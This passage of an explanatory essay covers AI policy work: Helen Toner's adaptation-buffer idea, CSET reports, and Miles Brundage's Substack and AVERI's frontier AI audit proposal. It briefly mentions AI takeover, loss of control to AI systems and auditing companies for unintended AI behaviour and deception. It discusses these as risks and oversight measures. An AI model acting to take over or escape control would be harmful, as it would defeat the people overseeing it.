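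The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, raised the related objection that many people who favour nonproliferation think no affordable defence against engineered pandemics exists, which would leave nothing useful to do with the time. Toner answered that the models will spread anyway, so money and effort should go mainly to resilience. Her answer is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a delay of a few years, which may be achievable and which she partly supports. Toner suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation only want such a delay, and that they talk about terrorists because their real fear, an AI takeover, sounds stranger. If she is right, the practical disagreement may be mostly about how long to delay and how much to spend on defences in the meantime.

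### Where the idea came from and who took it up

Toner coined the phrase, but much of the reasoning was already in print. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a research paper from May 2024, had argued that controlling which AI systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with harmful ones. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given ability at a given level of spread. Toner does not mention the paper in her post.

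The earlier work, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, is more systematic. It sorts adaptations into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage afterwards. It applies this scheme to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, the last of which Toner leaves out. It also describes a three-step cycle through which a society can keep adapting, and treats resilience as the capacity to carry out that cycle.

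Toner mainly adds timing. The 2024 definition takes the level of spread as given, whereas she focuses on how long it takes to reach that level and what to do before then. She also gave the idea a name that people can use in conversation. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a newsletter version of the older framework, brought its ideas to Substack too, using AI-written scam emails as an example.

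The clearest evidence that people took up Toner's phrase comes from interviews. Nathan Labenz discussed it with her on The Cognitive Revolution before most readers could have seen the post, and Wiblin gave it a section of his interview five months later. One reader commented under the post about having argued almost exactly this "internally", without saying where. The post had 78 likes in 2025, compared with 350 for Toner's most popular essay that spring. All this shows that specialists found the phrase useful, but not that any official changed a decision because of it. Even if one had, it would be hard to know whether to credit the post or the 2024 paper, which made a similar case.

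### A report on automated AI research

Toner's most popular essay appeared on 30 June 2025 and discussed unresolved debates about the future of AI, including how far AI can improve AI. CSET held a closed workshop on that last question in July. The resulting report came out in January 2026, nearly seven months after the essay.

The extra time allowed the report to draw on other people's knowledge. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) has fourteen authors and describes a day and a half of discussion among people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Because the meeting was private, company employees could describe how they worked. One said he had used internal AI tools to produce around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. A machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen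 tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

These are anecdotes from people who chose to attend, and they do not measure how much faster AI research has become. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. But the anecdotes helped establish that the companies' heavy use of their own models was not just marketing, which an outside writer would have had trouble confirming.

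The participants disagreed about what comes next. Some expected automation to speed up until AI systems ran the whole research process, while others expected progress to level off much earlier. Toner explained to 80,000 Hours why evidence might not settle this. People who expect a plateau can read fast progress as a sign that AI will reach its limits sooner. People who expect an explosion can read failures, such as an AI agent that cannot click the right button, as small defects that will let progress speed up again once they are fixed. The workshop's organisers found it surprisingly difficult to get the two camps to make different predictions about the period before a plateau or explosion.

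The participants did broadly agree that an explosive scenario was possible and that governments should prepare for it now. The report recommends collecting better indicators of how far companies have automated their research, since outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies volunteer. It also points out that the first transparency laws for frontier AI do not focus on this. An essayist can make the same recommendation, but cannot report that people from rival companies and opposing camps accepted the reason for it.

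Axios covered the report in its newsletter on 27 January, according to CSET's *1 big thing* (2026). TIME quoted Toner in an August article on the same subject, according to CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026). IFP made the most substantial use of the report in its 23 recommendations. Fist and colleagues say they build on CSET's findings when they propose that companies disclose, among other things, how well AI performs specific research tasks, how far they have automated their own work, and any incidents that result.

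That citation is weaker evidence of reach than it looks, because Saif Khan worked on both documents. He helped organise CSET's workshop or draft its report, and then co-wrote IFP's recommendations. People often take ideas from one Washington institution to another in this way, and someone counting citations would mistake that for one think tank persuading another.

### What the data team can do

CSET does some work that almost no writer could do alone. For a report published in September 2025, its researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the People's Liberation Army, China's military. They found the suppliers included newer, smaller companies and universities without traditional defence ties, as well as large state-owned contractors.

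In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, the host, Jordan Schneider, said he could now program in two hours a data visualisation he once thought needed CSET's staff and budget. Toner replied that a team can still do more with the same tools. CSET used language models to read the contracts, and its data scientists tested when they needed an expensive model and when a cheaper one would do. In other work, they matched different names for one organisation across huge datasets, so that "Google London" and "DeepMind" both count as Google. A solo writer with good AI tools could probably attempt more of this each year, but checking the results takes longer to automate. CSET also has translators who know which English term matches a piece of Communist Party jargon.

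CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what happened to the contracts study. The Wall Street Journal covered it as an exclusive. CSET then held a conference centered on it, where the main speaker was John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. CSET also says the study informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. Think tanks write annual reports partly for donors, and this one names no decision that the study changed. But Moolenaar's appearance at least shows that the work reached someone with power over the subject.

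CSET's early research on chipmaking equipment is more likely to have changed policy. In 2019 its staff identified machines that China could not easily replace, such as the advanced lithography machines that only one Dutch company makes. The United States and its allies later restricted their export, though other groups had also been working on the question. Toner told 80,000 Hours that she still thinks these controls were sound, but that governments have not enforced them particularly well because the debate moved on to the chips themselves.

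### Individual names and institutional ones

Toner sees a shift in Washington from institutional brands to individual ones, and told ChinaTalk that CSET was working out how to respond. Some of her staff want to build a public profile. Others, especially those who came from the intelligence agencies, react with "shoot me before you make me go on Twitter". If policy debate ran on personal newsletters, it would lose much of what these people know. At CSET they can publish their research in a report and rely on the institution to draw attention to it.

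Toner told 80,000 Hours that in Washington she still meets people who know CSET but have never heard of her, while on the West Coast she is more likely to meet people who know her only from OpenAI's board. She believes her professional standing in Washington made it easier to vote against Altman, because people in Silicon Valley could not destroy that standing.

She also believes a think tank has options between posting a paper on its website and playing political dirty tricks. CSET's staff have sought out the relevant officials from the beginning, briefed them and worked with congressional teams on legislation. When the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment in Chinese technology, CSET's staff asked officials how they would enforce the limits and whether they had the information to do it. Such questions are most useful before a rule is final, and they may never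 appear in CSET's publications.

This access depends on officials believing that CSET has no fixed agenda, so its funding matters. Toner told 80,000 Hours that much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation where she once worked, and that industry supplied a very small part. CSET's 2025 donor list complicates this a little, because Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is one of two donors listed as giving at least $1 million. Apple gave between $15,000 and $99,999, and the chipmaker Nvidia, which has a large stake in export controls, gave less than $15,000. Toner says funders value CSET's independence. She also says CSET keeps industry money separate from its findings, but readers have to take that largely on trust.

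Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the paper Toner attacked in her newsletter, is on the same list, with a gift of between $100,000 and $999,999. The list does not show whether he gave before or after her post, and one post cannot prove that CSET is independent. Still, Toner, its director of strategy, publicly called his plan ineffective and a threat to freedom, which suggests that he does not control her opinions.

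### Testimony under CSET's name

On 22 April 2026 Toner testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee as CSET's interim executive director, at a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. Her main subject was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. CSET (2026) reports that she found strong evidence of Chinese companies doing this with American models. She recommended measures such as sharing intelligence about attacks and helping companies watch for misuse of their models, which would also help against other threats.

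Toner's written testimony kept to CSET's usual subjects, but her answers to questions went further. She told Senator Josh Hawley that, as things stood, AI itself would win any AI race between the United States and China. She said America should stay ahead of China but would gain nothing if AI overran the planet in the process. These remarks were closer to the speculative material she had reserved for Rising Tide, but she made them on the record and under CSET's name.

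The newsletter probably had little to do with the invitation. Toner had testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in June 2019, when CSET was a few months old and Rising Tide was almost six years from launching. She had also testified about AI trade secrets before a House subcommittee in May 2025, a month after the launch.

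## Miles Brundage's Substack and the campaign for outside AI audits

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years. He led its policy research team and later advised its executives and board on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In October 2024 he resigned and explained why in a Substack post, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*.

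One of his reasons was that he could not publish on every topic he thought important, because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's rules himself, but the constraints had "become too much" for him. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry, because those proposing them have money at stake, and he was sure his own analysis had contained some bias. A further reason was that he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they should do.

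Brundage hoped that leaving would make his warnings more persuasive. He had come to believe that most policymakers won't act on AI unless they think the problem is urgent, and that people often dismiss an AI company's claims of urgency as hype. He would lose some inside information, but he thought the public evidence was strong enough. Ball made roughly the opposite choice in 2026, when he joined OpenAI on terms that exempt his newsletter from company review.

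The post also said that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. This criticism was milder than it sounds, because Brundage didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree, and he distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He offered little evidence for the claim, and readers had reason to take it seriously mainly because readiness had been his job at OpenAI, the company he was leaving.

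Brundage thanks 29 people for comments on earlier versions of the post, including Sam Altman and Jason Kwon of OpenAI and the economist Tyler Cowen. Few think-tank reports get that many readers before publication, but none of these people had to approve the post, as a think tank's reviewers might have to.

Brundage had written that most people who could work at OpenAI should, but some readers took his resignation as one more protest by the company's safety staff. The blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted on the wiki page *Dean Ball*, joked that he was from "OpenAI Safety Team Quitting Incident #25018" and pointed readers to his Substack. Fifteen months later, Fortune still identified him by his old job when Kahn (2026) covered his next project, under the headline *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

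### A newsletter for specialists

The earliest posts on Brundage's Substack, listed in Reletter's *Miles's Substack*, gave advice on careers in AI policy and scored humanity's progress on AI governance. Its archive shows 12 items between 15 January and 19 June 2025, including a podcast transcript and a notice of an article he co-wrote. He therefore posted about once every two weeks, roughly half Ball's rate before joining the White House. The items with visible counts had between 6 and 47 likes, fewer than Toner's post on the adaptation buffer.

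On 15 January, Brundage commented on the second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, judging that big companies could mostly comply with its most intensive requirements. Likes are a poor measure of such a post, because the people drafting the code were a small audience but could use the comment while the text was still open. He could also respond quickly to events. On 11 February, the day Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI summit in Paris, Brundage published an "emergency blog post" about the speech from a Paris airport.

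In March 2025 Ball published a proposal for private governance, in which private bodies would do much of the work of setting and checking safety standards for AI companies. Brundage considered writing a long reply but had other deadlines, so he commented on a Google Doc copy instead, as he explains in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*. Ball answered some of the comments, and Brundage posted the link so anyone could read the exchange and join in. The two reached no conclusion, and Brundage wasn't sure he endorsed everything he had said.

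A think tank would be unlikely to publish margin notes that their author might not stand behind. But readers could watch two people with different politics test an idea while it was still changing, which finished reports seldom allow. Ball later became an adviser to the organisation Brundage founded and co-wrote its main paper. The dialogue may have helped lead to this, but the two already knew each other's work.

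### DeepSeek as a test of speed

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download it. American technology shares fell a week later, and commentators argued over whether R1 showed that US export controls on advanced chips had failed.

Brundage responded before the shares fell, in an interview he recorded on 24 January. ChinaTalk published the transcript the next day as *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*. He argued that DeepSeek had become efficient because it lacked chips, but would still have done better with more of them. If having fewer chips were an advantage, he pointed out, the United States could help its own companies by taking theirs away. He said the controls were imperfect and had not stopped Chinese AI,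 but that this did not make them counterproductive.

Think tanks followed a few days later. On 27 January, Rinehart (2025) wrote in the American Enterprise Institute's *AI’s Emerging Paradox* that R1 challenged the assumption that leading AI needs massive computing resources. The next day in Lawfare, Ball's *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* defended the export controls but argued that R1 exposed weaknesses in American AI policy. On 29 January, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. A day later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) supported the controls.

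Brundage's own essay, *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, came out on 2 February, after all of these. He had first pitched it to several newspapers as an op-ed, then put it on Substack because the topic was time-sensitive. He asked readers to share it so that it might "somewhat approximate the impact of an op-ed". He evidently thought a newspaper would give the argument more influence than his own mailing list would, and trying to place it in one probably delayed the essay by several days.

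Toner had not yet launched Rising Tide and was probably on parental leave, so her case says little about either format.

Newsletters had no clear speed advantage here. Brundage was first because a podcast host with a large newsletter invited him to talk, and Ball's piece appeared in an edited outlet. The think tanks kept pace by publishing short commentaries instead of full reports, which took much longer. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published a full report on DeepSeek, Huawei and export controls on 7 March, 46 days after R1's release. He then cited it in written testimony to Congress, where a detailed study was still useful after the news had passed.

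### Which claims held up

The main claim in Brundage's essay has held up well. He wrote that each advance in AI soon becomes cheaper to copy, so the United States would not have a monopoly on the most capable systems, even if it stayed ahead. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, the company estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Companies have reasons to overstate how good their own models are, but even if Chinese companies were six to 12 months behind, as Toner estimated the previous September, the American lead would be short.

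His figure for how quickly DeepSeek had caught up was less reliable. He said on ChinaTalk that R1 had followed o1 by about two months, which is defensible if one counts from the full version of o1. But in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, dates its evaluation of o1-preview to 12 September 2024, more than four months before R1. OpenAI had also held its model back for some time before announcing it, as the Astral Codex Ten post pointed out, so the release dates made the gap look smaller than it was.

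The early commentaries also differed in how carefully they treated DeepSeek's costs. Rinehart wrote that DeepSeek had matched the best American models "at a fraction of the cost", but added that its models still weren't cheap. Three days later, *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, described the low cost as alleged. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (5 February 2025) traced the widely quoted figure of $5.6 million to a model DeepSeek had reported in December, before R1.

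The extra days also gave RAND time to cover the export controls in more detail. The version published in The Wire China explains that the first rules, from October 2022, let Nvidia sell China the H800, a chip about as good for this purpose as the banned H100. Officials noticed the mistake within a month but didn't fix it until October 2023. If the rules had worked, DeepSeek would have had to use a chip with 6.7 times worse computing performance. This account supports Brundage's claim that a flawed policy can still be worth keeping, and it explains the flaw better than he did.

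The Brookings argument is harder to judge because, although Chinese companies kept advancing under the controls, nobody can observe how they would have done without them. As Brundage noted, DeepSeek's chief executive had said that bans on advanced chips were the company's main problem, which counts against the idea that the controls helped it. The controls could still push China to build its own chip industry in the longer term, and Brundage admitted he was unsure about that.

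Brundage answered quickly and mostly correctly because he had worked at OpenAI and already understood how models like o1 were trained. A newsletter author without that background could have published as quickly but been wrong.

### Why Brundage founded a think tank

Brundage planned from the start to work through a nonprofit as well as a newsletter. In his departure post, he said he would start or join one, and asked for potential co-founders and people who knew how to run one. He co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and announced it publicly on 15 January 2026. He told Kahn that AVERI is a think tank that wants to establish auditing for AI companies without becoming a large auditing business itself.

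Brundage had proposed outside audits before he started the Substack, in a multi-author paper he points to in *The Launch of AVERI*. But he developed part of the argument in the newsletter, where he wrote in May 2025 that policymakers should pay more attention to a company's overall safety practices and less to individual AI systems. This became one of the main principles of AVERI's first paper.

The launch post also explains why more essays would not have been enough. A general proposal leaves open questions such as when a company should show auditors its training process and whether auditors should have to use company laptops. Someone has to write standards that answer these questions, build tools for audits, and try them at a real company. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff and two years of work.

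Brundage still used Substack for arguments he wasn't ready to defend in full. For the launch post, he asked several AI models to score how much outside scrutiny AI and other technologies receive, and he put the scores in a chart. He told readers not to take the chart's details too seriously and to read the paper instead.

### What the auditing paper proposes

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should not be left to verify their own safety claims. Publishing more information can't fully solve the problem, they argue, because many important details are confidential for good reasons and interpreting them takes expertise. They propose that independent experts, much like financial auditors, see the confidential material, check the company's claims against it, and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

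The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally and how its managers make safety decisions. Because models change often, an audit's conclusion would lapse once its assumptions were no longer true.

The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence they justify:

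- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors have limited access and depend heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends this as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 involves more confidential information and a broader look at the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, which Kahn reports would be strong enough for international agreements.

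Brundage and colleagues also worry about bad auditors. They want rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They recommend a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the body Congress created for financial auditing after the Enron scandal. To create demand for audits, they suggest that governments require them when buying AI systems, and that insurers get clear answers on whether they can exclude AI risks from policies.

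The proposal's hardest problem may be staffing. Few people understand both AI and auditing, and AI companies can pay them more. Brundage told Kahn that mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, nonprofits and universities could do the job. This seems plausible for level 1, but level 2 requires a company-wide investigation, which would need many more such teams.

### What an institution adds

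The paper has 48 authors, among them the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Ball, and staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI models. They bring knowledge of insurance, law and security testing that Brundage would have had trouble matching alone. The list suggests that the idea appeals to people with different politics, but the paper is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks because, according to a note on the first page, authors other than Brundage don't necessarily endorse every claim. Some authors work for organisations that could gain from audits, including two from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that helped fund AVERI.

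A newsletter could hardly have run AVERI's August 2026 pilot with Google. Testing a private model usually means sending the questions to the company that owns it, which could then train on them. The company could instead hand over its model, but companies almost never do. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the pilot avoided both. AVERI and Google approved the code in advance, then placed the encrypted questions and the encrypted model in a protected part of a Google computer. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

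The test covered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, and AVERI gave its findings to Google confidentially, so the public learned nothing about the model's safety. AVERI also couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the protected system was working as promised. Still, the pilot showed that outsiders can test a company's private model without the company seeing their questions, which weakens one common objection to audits.

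AVERI doesn't accept cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, but it does accept free use of the companies' models and donations from their other employees. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the Google pilot. This resolves a question he left open in his departure post, when OpenAI had offered to support his new organisation and he worried about how accepting would look.

### The audit commitments of 2026

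The clearest legal version of the idea is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to commission annual independent audits from January 2028. The law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and neither California nor New York requires such audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against outside standards too.

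AVERI endorsed the bill, which makes this the best candidate for influence on a law. But the endorsement doesn't show that AVERI was responsible for the audit requirement. Better evidence would be that its staff had suggested the clause, or that a legislator had changed position after hearing from them.

In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its work from inside the company. They can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. This resembles the access that AVERI's paper recommends, and staff from three of the four organisations co-wrote the paper. However, METR was already testing GPT-4 with OpenAI in March 2023, almost three years before AVERI's launch, so the assessors' experience may have shaped the paper more than the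 paper shaped OpenAI's decision.

The White House commitments are harder still to trace. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with President Trump that focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the audits themselves.

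AVERI has personal links to the people involved. Ball advised AVERI at its launch and by December worked at OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, who had hired him at the White House, attended the meeting that produced the deadlines. The idea could have spread through these links, but nobody involved seems to have said publicly that it did. The published deadlines also lack the paper's distinctive features, such as assurance levels and a body to oversee auditors. Those features would have been better evidence of a connection than a general call for audits.

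Avani Desai (2026), the CEO of Schellman, had asked in *Fortune* a month earlier who would audit the auditors under the accord. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but Brundage had raised a similar worry at AVERI's launch, warning that auditors might produce many low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines. The White House published its timetable on 3 December, leaving companies without an auditor four weeks to find one.
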